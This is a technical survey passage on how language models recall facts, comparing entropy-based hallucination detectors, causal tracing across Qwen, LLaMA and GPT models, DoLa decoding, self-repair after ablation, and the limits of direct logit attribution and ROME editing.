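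The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of three models on four question-answering datasets, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The scores below are AUROC values, the probability that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5. The second number in each cell is the score of ICR Probe, an earlier detector that uses a single measure of how the residual stream changes at each layer.

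| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.928 / 0.844 | 0.927 / 0.814 | 0.943 / 0.841 | 0.911 / 0.800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.905 / 0.808 | 0.906 / 0.738 | 0.924 / 0.787 | 0.810 / 0.775 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.914 / 0.767 | 0.917 / 0.757 | 0.943 / 0.791 | 0.886 / 0.740 |

TriLens beat all six baselines in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, where a classifier trained directly on the model's internal vectors scored 0.830. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the text, scored between 0.53 and 0.75.

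Most of the signal is already in the residual stream, whose entropies alone give an average score of 0.868. Adding the entropies of the attention and MLP outputs raises the score to 0.909. In Gemma-2, the attention outputs add more than the MLP outputs on every dataset. In the other two models, the MLP outputs add more on TriviaQA.

Yang and colleagues also tested the stream's entropy at each layer separately to find the most useful one. Counting from zero, these were:

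| Model | Layers in model | HaluEval | SQuAD2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 1 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 21 | 4 | 27 | 27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 11 | 31 | 31 |

The best layer varies with both the model and the dataset. For HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the best layer is the last or second-to-last in all three models. For the other two datasets, it ranges from layer 1 to layer 21. The scores at these best layers are between 0.63 and 0.86, so no single layer matches the full detector.

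The entropy in the early layers is hard to explain as a failure of recall. After two or three layers, Gemma-2 has done little of the processing that leads to an answer, and logit-lens readings are least reliable there. The entropy at that depth more likely reflects the text's wording. TriLens is also applied to answers prepared by the researchers, not answers the model generates, so high entropy could be the model's response to an unlikely word rather than a trace of the process that would produce a wrong answer.

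When the researchers trained the detector on one dataset and tested it on another, it scored 0.848 on average, compared with 0.907 on the dataset it was trained on, so it does not rely entirely on patterns specific to one dataset.

*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach on six models' own answers. Its classifier used the entropy of the decoded residual stream at each layer and measures such as the output token's rank. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85. It scored lower than TriLens for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B but slightly higher for Qwen2.5-7B, though the two studies differ in too many ways for a close comparison.

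The final layer's entropy and the output token's probability there were among the most informative features, so such detectors partly measure ordinary confidence in the output. Earlier layers also carry useful information, because a classifier that used only them did better than one that used only the last layer. Liu and colleagues also measured how much each MLP block changes the decoded prediction. This measure predicted errors on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77, but barely beat chance on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. A large MLP contribution therefore isn't a general sign that the model has recalled the right fact.

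### Why prediction is not explanation

Entropy doesn't depend on which words the probabilities belong to. If a reading gives Warsaw 80 percent and Kraków and Gdańsk 10 percent each, its entropy is 0.64 nats. Swapping the probabilities of Warsaw and Kraków leaves the entropy unchanged, although the leading answer is now wrong. A detector built on entropy can work only if the probabilities tend to be more concentrated, or less, for wrong answers than for right ones. Even when it works, it cannot show whether the model lacked the fact, failed to select it or copied a false one from the prompt.

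Some errors may involve the same process as correct recall. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers based on real associations with the subject from wrong answers unrelated to what the model knows about it. The association-based errors follow a recall process similar to that of correct answers. Detectors that use internal states scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors in a LLaMA model. Many of the errors that Yu and colleagues attribute to extraction would be association-based, since their subjects are strongly associated with the wrong answer. A detector could do well overall by catching the unrelated errors and still miss the association-based ones, which are often more plausible.

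An explanation of a wrong answer has to identify what produced it and show that changing that cause changes the output. The experiments on L10H7 and L11H10 come closest, because decoding identifies these two heads and altering them changes the model's top answer. However, the experiments explain how GPT-2 small avoids repeating a word, not how it recalls that Apple developed the iPhone.

Other errors may not have such a small set of causes. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines a web-browsing agent that tries to use page elements that don't exist. In failed runs, the decoded residual stream settles by layers 21 to 27 on labels such as "Search" and "Enter", which are common on websites but absent from the page, whereas in successful runs it settles on labels that are present. The readings show what kind of mistake the agent is making, but when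 the researchers added noise to the attention heads one at a time, most heads had only a small effect and none stood out as the cause.

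## Whether the pattern holds in Qwen and other model families

Studies of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J led to the account that early MLP blocks gather facts at the subject and attention later carries the answer to the end of the prompt. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* tested the first half of this account on 17 models: five GPT models, three LLaMA 3 models, five Qwen2.5 models, and four DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek models are Qwen or LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1. For each model, the researchers sampled 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly and ran three tests focused on the last subject position.

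### Restoring, severing and knocking out

The restoration test is causal tracing applied to one attention or MLP output at a time. It adds noise to the subject, restores that output to its undamaged value, and measures the average rise in the answer's probability, called the restoration effect. This effect was high for early MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, and notably high for early attention outputs in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on it.

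The severing test shows which blocks the recovery depends on. The researchers again restored the stream in a noisy run, but held selected attention or MLP outputs at their noisy values. They used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to choose the layers where the restoration effects were most concentrated. If the recovery depends on these outputs, the restoration effect should shrink. The table shows how much of it disappeared.

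| Model | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |

On this test, Qwen and LLaMA both depend heavily on the MLP blocks and very little on attention, which contradicts the impression from the restoration test.

For the third test, the researchers set the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject position to zero in five consecutive layers, starting from each layer in turn. They collected the model's top 50 tokens, T, and a set O of words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, then computed

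objects rate = 100 × |{t ∈ T : sim(t, o) ≥ 0.7 for some o in O}| / |T|

Here sim is the cosine between two words' vectors in Sentence-BERT, a separate model that represents meaning. The measure resembles Geva and colleagues' attributes rate but also counts near-synonyms as matches. For example, "purchase" and "buy" match with a score of 0.87, but "movie" and "cinema" score 0.68 and do not.

Zeroing early MLP outputs cut the objects rate substantially in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek relative, zeroing early attention outputs also cut the rate substantially. The paper concludes that Qwen-based models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

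### Whether attention stores the facts

The researchers trust the objects rate more than the severing test because information can still arrive through other attention layers when they sever one. An MLP block works on each position separately, so severing it interrupts the processing directly. They argue that zeroing blocks attention's output completely and so reveals its real contribution.

Other attention layers may plausibly compensate, but then the model doesn't strictly need the severed layers to recall the fact. The third test also changes several things at once. It replaces noisy values with zeros, which can themselves do harm, and it counts words related to the subject instead of measuring the answer's probability. The number of related words that remain may not show whether the model still gives the right answer.

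The three results may be compatible if early attention passes on the subject's identity and MLP blocks use it to look up facts. In the restoration test, a clean attention output would then put the subject's identity back into a noisy stream. In the severing test, the restored stream would already contain the identity, so attention would add little, but the MLP blocks would still have to look up the facts. Zeroing early attention would lower the objects rate because the MLP blocks would no longer receive a clear identity. Attention in Pythia's first two layers has a similar role, combining the parts of an athlete's name.

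The researchers checked whether multi-token names explain the result. They rewrote their prompts so that every subject was a single token, and early attention in the Qwen-based models still had strong restoration effects, so combining name fragments can't be the whole explanation. However, the check doesn't show that attention stores facts, because an attention block can also read the token at its own position and pass on a transformed copy.

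Other experiments on Qwen2.5 give early attention a smaller role. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced recall in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. In both models, the main early site was the early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last subject position; in Qwen, early attention also made a secondary contribution. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, found that in Qwen2.5-7B, attention effects were largest in roughly the first five layers and MLP effects in the middle layers. From the summed effects, they set attention's share at 0.3 in Qwen and 0.1 in Mistral-7B.

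They then used these shares to edit facts in both kinds of block. After 500 edits on one dataset, their method succeeded 92.1 percent of the time in Qwen, compared with 91.1 percent for MEMIT, which edits only MLP blocks. In Mistral, the figures were 86.2 and 83.6 percent. The gain was smaller in Qwen, though one would expect it to be larger there if it came from editing facts stored in attention.

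There is good evidence that early attention matters more at the subject in Qwen2.5 than in most of the GPT and LLaMA models tested, but only weak evidence that it replaces the MLP blocks. Even the cross-architecture study's appendix describes both attention and the MLP blocks as contributing in the Qwen family.

### Exceptions within families

Model family doesn't reliably predict whether the pattern holds. In GPT-2 Large, early attention also had a significant restoration effect. LLaMA-3.2-3B showed no clear attention effect in the restoration test, but its objects rate fell clearly when the researchers zeroed early attention. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave inconsistent results. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) found that the effects of severing MLP blocks and severing attention differed most in layers 3 to 10, and it edited the MLP blocks there.

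Related models tend to share a pattern. The DeepSeek models built on Qwen generally resemble Qwen in the restoration test, and the one built on LLaMA resembles LLaMA. Park and Jo found the same secondary attention effect in Dream, a model that starts from Qwen2.5's weights but learns to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Both cases suggest the pattern forms during the original training and persists through considerable further training.

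The cause of the difference between the two groups is unknown. The cross-architecture study compared MLP size, number of attention heads, type of attention, tokenizer and vocabulary size, and none of them separated the groups. For example, Qwen and LLaMA 3 are in different groups, but both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. The models also differ in training data and optimization, so comparing finished models can't isolate one cause. Training otherwise identical models with one design choice changed would be a better test.

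### DoLa and the shape of the answer curves

Differences between models also matter for methods that use logit-lens readings to improve answers. Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *DoLa*, proposed decoding by contrasting layers, on the idea that a correct answer gains probability in later layers even if it doesn't end up first. The method decodes the stream after several earlier layers and selects the layer P whose probabilities differ most from those of the final layer L. It then scores each token t by

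log (q_L(t) / q_P(t))

where q_L and q_P are the token's probabilities at the two layers. A softmax turns the scores into new probabilities. DoLa excludes tokens whose final probability is too far below the top token's, since an absurd word could otherwise win by rising from almost nothing.

Suppose the final layer gives Kraków 50 percent and Warsaw 40, and the earlier layer gives them 25 and 5 percent. Kraków's probability has doubled and Warsaw's has grown eightfold, so DoLa picks Warsaw. If both had 5 percent at the earlier layer, Kraków would stay ahead. For two tokens a and b with logits z, the difference between their scores is

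[z_L(a) − z_L(b)] − [z_P(a) − z_P(b)]

DoLa therefore changes the order only if the earlier layer favours the wrong token by more than the final layer does.

Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa improved LLaMA models' scores by 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested ten models and found that the gains rarely carried over. The table gives the percentage of questions where the model preferred the single correct option, and the percentage of probability it gave to correct options when there were several. The DoLa results use the settings that worked best on the first measure.

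| Model | Single correct option, without / with DoLa | Several correct options, without / with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 / 32 | 41 / 52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 / 26 | 37 / 52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 / 29 | 43 / 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 / 32 | 49 / 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 / 32 | 48 / 48 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 / 25 | 40 / 40 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 / 37 | 58 / 51 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 / 34 | 54 / 54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 / 35 | 56 / 56 |
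| Qwen 2 72B | 44 / 39 | 63 / 46 |

Da Silva and colleagues plotted the decoded probabilities of correct and incorrect answers at every layer and found that the curves differ between models. In OLMo, the answers' probabilities spike in late layers, a pattern already present early in training. Gemma 2 9B gives its top token a probability near 1 even in early layers. The researchers argue that an earlier layer offers little useful contrast when the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stay low and begin to rise at the same layer.

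That explanation is incomplete, because they describe the same joint rise in Llama 1 and Pythia, which DoLa helped, and in Llama 3 and Mistral, which it didn't. Probability curves also hide differences near zero. Early probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 percent would look identical on the plot, but DoLa would treat them very differently. A steady rise in a token's logit can also look like a late spike in its probability. If 100,000 other tokens have a logit of 0, a token with a logit of 6 has a probability of 0.4 percent, and one with a logit of 12 has 62 percent. Such a steady rise may be why Yan and Jia saw Llama 3 and Mistral promote answers from the middle layers.

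Studies also disagree about the benchmark results. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, found that DoLa raised Mistral-7B's score on the several-answer measure from 48.0 to 56.3, and Gemma-7B's from 47.5 to 57.7. They followed the original evaluation protocol, whereas Da Silva and colleagues changed the scoring because the original summed scores that were not log-probabilities, which can favour answers of a certain length. This change alone lowered the DoLa score for Llama 1 from 64 to 52, so scoring may explain part of the disagreement over Mistral.

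The best layers to contrast vary by dataset, even within one model. Using validation, Sakai and colleagues selected the upper half of LLaMA-7B for TruthfulQA and the lower half for FACTOR, a test of factual text completion. A layer that works well on one dataset may be weak evidence of where the model recalls facts in general.

### What to compare between models

Absolute layer numbers are a poor basis for comparing models of different depths. Layer 15 is the last of 16 layers in LLaMA-3.2-1B but only a third of the way through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. The cross-architecture study's main severing plots cover layers 0 to 15 in every model, although its appendix extends them to all layers. Its five-layer knockout also removes a different share of each model's attention or MLP blocks, with 31 percent removed in LLaMA-3.2-1B, 18 percent in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 10 percent in GPT-2 XL.

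Relative depth is a better basis for comparing models than layer number. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, searched for answers between 40 and 90 percent of the way through Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. But the stages of recall don't always occur at the same relative depth. By Hochman and colleagues' measure, the subject needs no further processing after an average of 14 percent of the depth in Llama 3.1 8B and 22 percent in Qwen3 8B. *ACE* (2025), a paper on editing facts used in multi-step questions, distinguishes "query" layers from the "value" layers they activate. In GPT-J, the query layers are mainly in the middle. In Qwen3-8B, they are deeper and sometimes overlap with the value layers, and the positions of both vary with the subject area.

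The order of events seems to transfer best. In both LLaMA 3 and Qwen2.5, Park and Jo found an early site at the last subject position, where MLP blocks dominate, and a late site at the end of the prompt, where attention dominates. Comparing the size of these effects requires another adjustment, because models differ in confidence. On the facts they traced, LLaMA's average probability for the right answer was 0.71 and Qwen's was 0.49. Park and Jo therefore divided each recovery by the amount the noise had removed:

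100 × (P_restored − P_noisy) / (P_clean − P_noisy)

The cross-architecture study reports raw differences in probability, which makes its effect sizes harder to compare between model families. For example, if restoring an output raises the answer's probability from 10 to 40 percent, it recovers three quarters of the loss in a model that started at 50 percent, but only three eighths in one that started at 90 percent.

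Identifying which blocks produce the answer requires more than the order of events. Ruscio and Thompson took the outputs of late blocks from a prompt the model answered correctly and inserted them into a run where it failed on a different wording of the same question. MLP outputs raised support for the right answer, while attention outputs had less consistent effects. A fuller comparison would run the same facts through each model and record the order of events, their relative depth, and the normalized effect of each kind of block.

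Nobody has yet made such a comparison across large recent models. The cross-architecture study covers models only up to 14 billion parameters. It includes neither R1 itself nor any mixture-of-experts model, a common design in which each token uses only a few of many MLP blocks. Da Silva and colleagues' DoLa experiments include models of up to 72 billion parameters, but decoded curves can't show which blocks supply an answer.

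Attention blocks also differ in newer models. *LSTMem* (2026) describes Qwen3.5-2B, in which only every fourth layer has full attention and the others use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of earlier tokens. Researchers can still decode or zero a linear-attention layer's output, but the usual attention knockout relies on a softmax over positions and has no direct equivalent there. Results from Qwen2.5 therefore may not apply even to later models in the same family.

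## Where a component's direct contribution differs from its causal effect

Decoding a component's output and removing the component can give very different estimates of how much it matters. The effect of removal is often smaller than the direct contribution, even though removal also deprives later components of input they may need. Some components with no direct contribution are nevertheless essential.

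### Direct, indirect and total effects

The total effect of removing a component is the change in the final logit when every later component recomputes its output from the altered stream. The direct effect is the change that would occur if all other components kept their original outputs. The indirect effect is the part that comes through later layers:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

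In this invented case, a head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Warsaw", but removing it lowers the final logit by only 0.6:

| Contribution to "Warsaw" | Intact model | Head removed |
|---|---|---|
| The head | +2.0 | 0 |
| A later attention head | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| A later MLP block | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Final logit | 5.6 | 5.0 |

The direct effect of the removal is −2.0. The later head then adds 0.8 more than before, and the MLP block takes away 0.6 less, so the indirect effect is +1.4 and the total effect is −0.6.

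*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives how a component's direct and total effects relate to decoding. If the final normalization scale stays fixed, the direct effect of setting an output to zero is its direct contribution with the sign reversed. If the output is instead replaced with one from another prompt, the direct effect is the difference between the two outputs' contributions. Decoding a component therefore measures its direct effect, while ablation measures its total effect.

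### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues compared direct contributions with causal effects in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They replaced one attention or MLP output at the last position with outputs from 15 other prompts in turn, and measured the change in the centred logit of the model's original top token. For most layers and prompts, the output's direct contribution to this logit was larger than the drop caused by replacing it.

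To find out why, they decoded every layer's output before and after each removal. In one example, after they removed the attention output of layer 18, the attention output of layer 20 contributed much more than before. They call this compensation the Hydra effect. Several late MLP blocks that had been lowering the top token's logit also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the response, but this figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the lost logit it restored.

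A toy model in the same paper shows why the two responses have different implications. A component writes x and a later component adds f, so the output is x + f. If f is always −x, removing the first component changes nothing because it never had a net effect. If f is zero in the intact model and supplies the missing amount after a removal, removing the first component also changes nothing, even though it produced the output in the intact model. In the table, the MLP block erases 0.6 of the head's contribution in the intact model, leaving a net 1.4. The other 0.8 of the compensation comes from a substitute that contributes only when the head is removed. A net 1.4 is therefore a better measure of how much the head raises "Warsaw" in the intact model than 2.0 or 0.6.

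Removing a whole layer's attention is a drastic change, and CounterFact covers only short factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single heads while models processed ordinary text. They tested Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using a million tokens of text for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

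If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. One study concentrated on the 2 percent of tokens to which each head contributed most, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every model it tested. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. In Pythia-410M, removing the same head could lower the logit by the head's full contribution on one token and improve the prediction on another. For some heads, the direct contribution hardly correlated with the effect of removal.

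Part of this repair needs no response from any other component. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some, although that model runs attention and MLP blocks in parallel and so has no component after them. The cause is the final normalization. If S is the scale before the removal and S′ the scale after it, and no later component changes its output,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

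Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream usually makes the stream shorter, so S′ is smaller than S and all the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so a 2 percent change of scale offsets almost half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda found that this mechanism offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

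Much of the remaining repair in the last MLP block came from a few neurons. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the block's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Many such neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less once the head was removed. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt, so they are hard to account for in advance.

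Researchers don't know why models repair damage that they never encounter in normal use. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction and many components correct whatever error remains. A later head would then do a job only if an earlier head had not already done it. They support this idea with a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributes less when its own output is added to its input. The backup behaviour that Yan and Jia suspect in the MLP blocks of Llama 3 and Mistral would also fit. However, heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to undergo self-repair, which is evidence against the idea.

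Ablation can still identify the main components, because a few usually matter far more than the rest. If a head contributes 2.0 and most others contribute 0.05, the effect of removing it stands out even when other components make up for 70 percent of the loss. Moderately important components are easier to miss.

### Outputs that later components erase

A large direct contribution can also mislead when nobody has removed anything. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented a case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. They measured how much of a head's output b remains in a later stream vector a with the projection ratio

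PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

which is 1 if the whole output is present and 0 if none is. After head 2 of layer 0 writes its output, the ratio stays near 1 until the attention block of layer 2, where it falls to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads write in the opposite direction and together remove a median of 90.7 percent of the output. When the researchers subtracted the early head's output from what these six heads read, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The later heads therefore erase the output because they read it.

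Direct logit attribution counts both the early head's output and the later heads' opposing output. Janiak and colleagues measured contributions to the logit difference between the model's two most likely tokens. When the early head appeared to favour one token, the six later heads tended to favour the other. The correlation between their contributions was −0.70, and on average the later heads cancelled 61 percent of the early head's contribution.

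The researchers then wrote four prompts on which the early head seems to help. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the head's output favours "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its output favoured "bottom" just as much. The head evidently writes much the same vector whatever its input, and that vector happens to align with "bottom". The other heads with large contributions to these predictions no longer made them when their inputs changed.

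A constant output could still affect a prediction, as a bias does, so the replacement test alone doesn't show that the head is irrelevant. The replacement test and the erasure together show that the head's large contribution explains very little about why the model predicted "bottom". Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different answers and adding activation patching. They studied one head in one small model, so their results don't show how common such cases are.

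Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern in much larger models. They compared each layer's combined attention and MLP output with the next layer's by cosine similarity, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If the two vectors are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of the first. The outputs of layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the network, and most of the cancelling seemed to come from the MLP blocks.

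The researchers tested whether the next layer responds to the previous one by scaling the previous layer's output before the next layer read it. The next layer opposed the output more when it was doubled and less when it was reduced. When the output was set to zero, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which resembles self-repair.

GPT-2 and Phi models lack this pattern, so it doesn't affect the GPT-2 results on capitals. It may affect layer-by-layer readings of Llama 3 and Mistral, at least in the middle layers, where Yan and Jia saw attention promote the subject. But a cosine between whole vectors doesn't show whether the next layer erases a particular word. One could check this by adding the direct contributions of neighbouring layers, since a contribution that isn't erased will remain in the sum.

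### Essential components with no direct contribution

A component can have a large causal effect without contributing directly to the prediction. Only outputs at the last position are added to the sum that determines the next word, so outputs at an earlier subject token such as "Poland" have a direct contribution of exactly zero, even if attention later carries their information forward. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect even at the last position.

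Causal tracing, which restores single vectors in a run where noise has been added to the subject, first led researchers to focus on the subject. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied it to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject position after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

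Meng and colleagues call these recoveries indirect effects because the subject's influence passes through the restored vector. Their term covers everything the restored vector later changes, so it differs from what McGrath and colleagues call the indirect effect.

Meng and colleagues also ran the severing test that a later study applied to Qwen and LLaMA models. When they severed the MLP outputs, restoring the stream had little effect in the lowest layers but still worked in higher layers. Severing attention did not produce this contrast. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers use the subject's identity to retrieve stored facts, which attention later copies to the last position.

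To test this conclusion, they developed ROME, a method that rewrites a fact in one MLP block. It treats the block's second matrix W as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. The key k encodes the subject, and an optimization finds a value v that makes the model give the new answer. The edited matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here Λ is proportional to v − Wk, and C summarizes the keys found in Wikipedia text. Including C keeps the edit's effect on other memories as small as possible. After such an edit, GPT-2 XL can say that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME installed 99.8 percent of the new answers on a standard editing test.

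In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer barely helps predict whether editing that layer will work, so successful editing does not confirm that the facts are in those blocks. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

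ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. That left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The maximum came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

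Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do. An edit at one layer can then override what other layers add. Tracing shows which vectors carry the fact in a particular run, whereas editing shows where a change can control the output. The study therefore doesn't refute the tracing results, but it means that ROME's success is poor evidence for them.

### Recall or amplification

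Suppose an MLP block at the last position adds 3 to the logit of "Warsaw". The block may be recalling the fact, with weights that turn "Poland" and "capital" into "Warsaw", or it may be strengthening a weak "Warsaw" signal that an earlier component wrote. The direct contribution is 3 in both cases, and removing the block has the same effect, so neither measurement distinguishes them. Yan and Jia faced this problem when they interpreted the MLP outputs of Llama 3 and Mistral.

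The two cases come apart when one changes the block's input, as in this invented example:

| Block's input | Added by a block that recalls | Added by a block that amplifies |
|---|---|---|
| "Poland" and a weak "Warsaw" signal | +3 | +3 |
| "Poland" and twice the "Warsaw" signal | +3 | +6 |
| "Poland" only | +3 | 0 |
| The "Warsaw" signal only | 0 | +3 |

Patrawala and colleagues' scaling experiment would suit such a test, but they applied it to whole layer outputs on general text. They also examined how each layer responds to small changes in its input along different directions. For some of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output, the response was almost equal and opposite to the change, nearly cancelling it. For others, the response was in the same direction as the change and about half its size. Layers therefore amplify part of the previous layer's output, but nobody has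 shown how often that part is the answer to a factual question.

A convincing test of whether a block recalls a fact or amplifies an answer already in its input would remove that answer and leave the subject in place. This is difficult because the residual stream may hold the answer in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't decode. Removing part of the input also changes its normalization, which rescales the rest. Swapping signals between prompts would avoid some of these problems. If the block's input combines "Poland" from one run with a "Paris" signal from another, a block that recalls should promote "Warsaw" and one that amplifies should promote "Paris".

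Chughtai and colleagues could swap Pythia's MLP outputs between athletes without harm on average, so those blocks can't have done much to recall or amplify a particular athlete's sport. On Niwa and colleagues' date questions, the MLP blocks do seem to produce the answer, although later blocks may still amplify what earlier ones produce.

Removing the MLP outputs of several layers at once can't show whether those layers recall an answer or amplify it, since the answer's probability would fall in either case. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, set the MLP outputs of seven consecutive layers to zero and measured the fall in the log-probability of correct answers to trivia questions. The fall was largest for layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and for layers 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B. Removing the most important span hardly affected function words, so the damage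 wasn't just a loss of fluency.

The component comparison also shows that the effects of separate removals are not additive. Zeroing MLP outputs lowered the log-probability by 9.59 and zeroing attention outputs lowered it by 3.86, but zeroing both lowered it by 8.44 rather than by their sum, 13.45. Zeroing both had a smaller effect than zeroing MLP outputs alone, which suggests that the remaining attention outputs lowered the log-probability somewhat once the MLP outputs were gone. Ryu and colleagues also found that the signal spiked more often on false statements than on true ones, so a large causal effect doesn't mean that the model has recalled a fact correctly.

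### Splitting a contribution into paths

Another approach is to divide a block's output according to where its input came from. In a network with two purely linear blocks, A₁ and A₂, an input x becomes

x + A₁x + A₂x + A₂A₁x

Each of the four terms corresponds to a path through the network. The second block's direct contribution is the sum of A₂x, computed from the original input, and A₂A₁x, computed from the first block's output. If x contains the subject and A₁x contains the answer, A₂x corresponds roughly to recall and A₂A₁x to amplification.

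Real blocks are nonlinear, so their response to a sum isn't the sum of their responses. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, approximate the division with jets, which describe a function near a chosen point by its value and its first k derivatives. For a second block γ₂ that reads x₀ + x₁,

γ₂(x₀ + x₁) ≈ w₀ Jᵏγ₂(x₀) + w₁ Jᵏγ₂(x₁)

Jᵏγ₂(x₀) is the approximation around x₀ alone, and the weights w₀ and w₁ add up to 1. Repeating the step through the network gives a set of paths from input to output, plus a remainder for whatever they miss. The logit lens is the simplest case, which sets k = 0 and expands the final normalization and unembedding around an intermediate stream vector. With k = 1 or more, the expansion can include some effects of early layers that the logit lens leaves out. Chen and colleagues think this is why the expansion gave more meaningful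 readings in GPT-Neo, where the logit lens works badly.

The method doesn't yet separate recall from amplification. The number of paths doubles with every layer and reaches about 281 trillion at 48 layers, so a researcher must choose which to examine. The choice of points and weights also affects the result, and the remainder need not shrink as k grows. On one sentence, GPT-Neo's expanded logits had a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the real ones, but matching the total doesn't prove that the division among paths is right. Chen and colleagues describe their experiments as mainly observational and suggest using the expansions to guide interventions. In factual recall, a path that seems to run from the subject through one MLP block to the answer would be a good candidate for path patching.

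### What direct contributions can answer

Direct contributions reliably show which components put the answer into the final vector in a particular run. They account for the whole logit, and any change in the logit must come through them or the normalization scale. They also work well for comparing two runs. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda decoded all the outputs before and after removing a component to find which others compensated. Direct contributions agree best with ablation in late layers, where few later components remain to respond.

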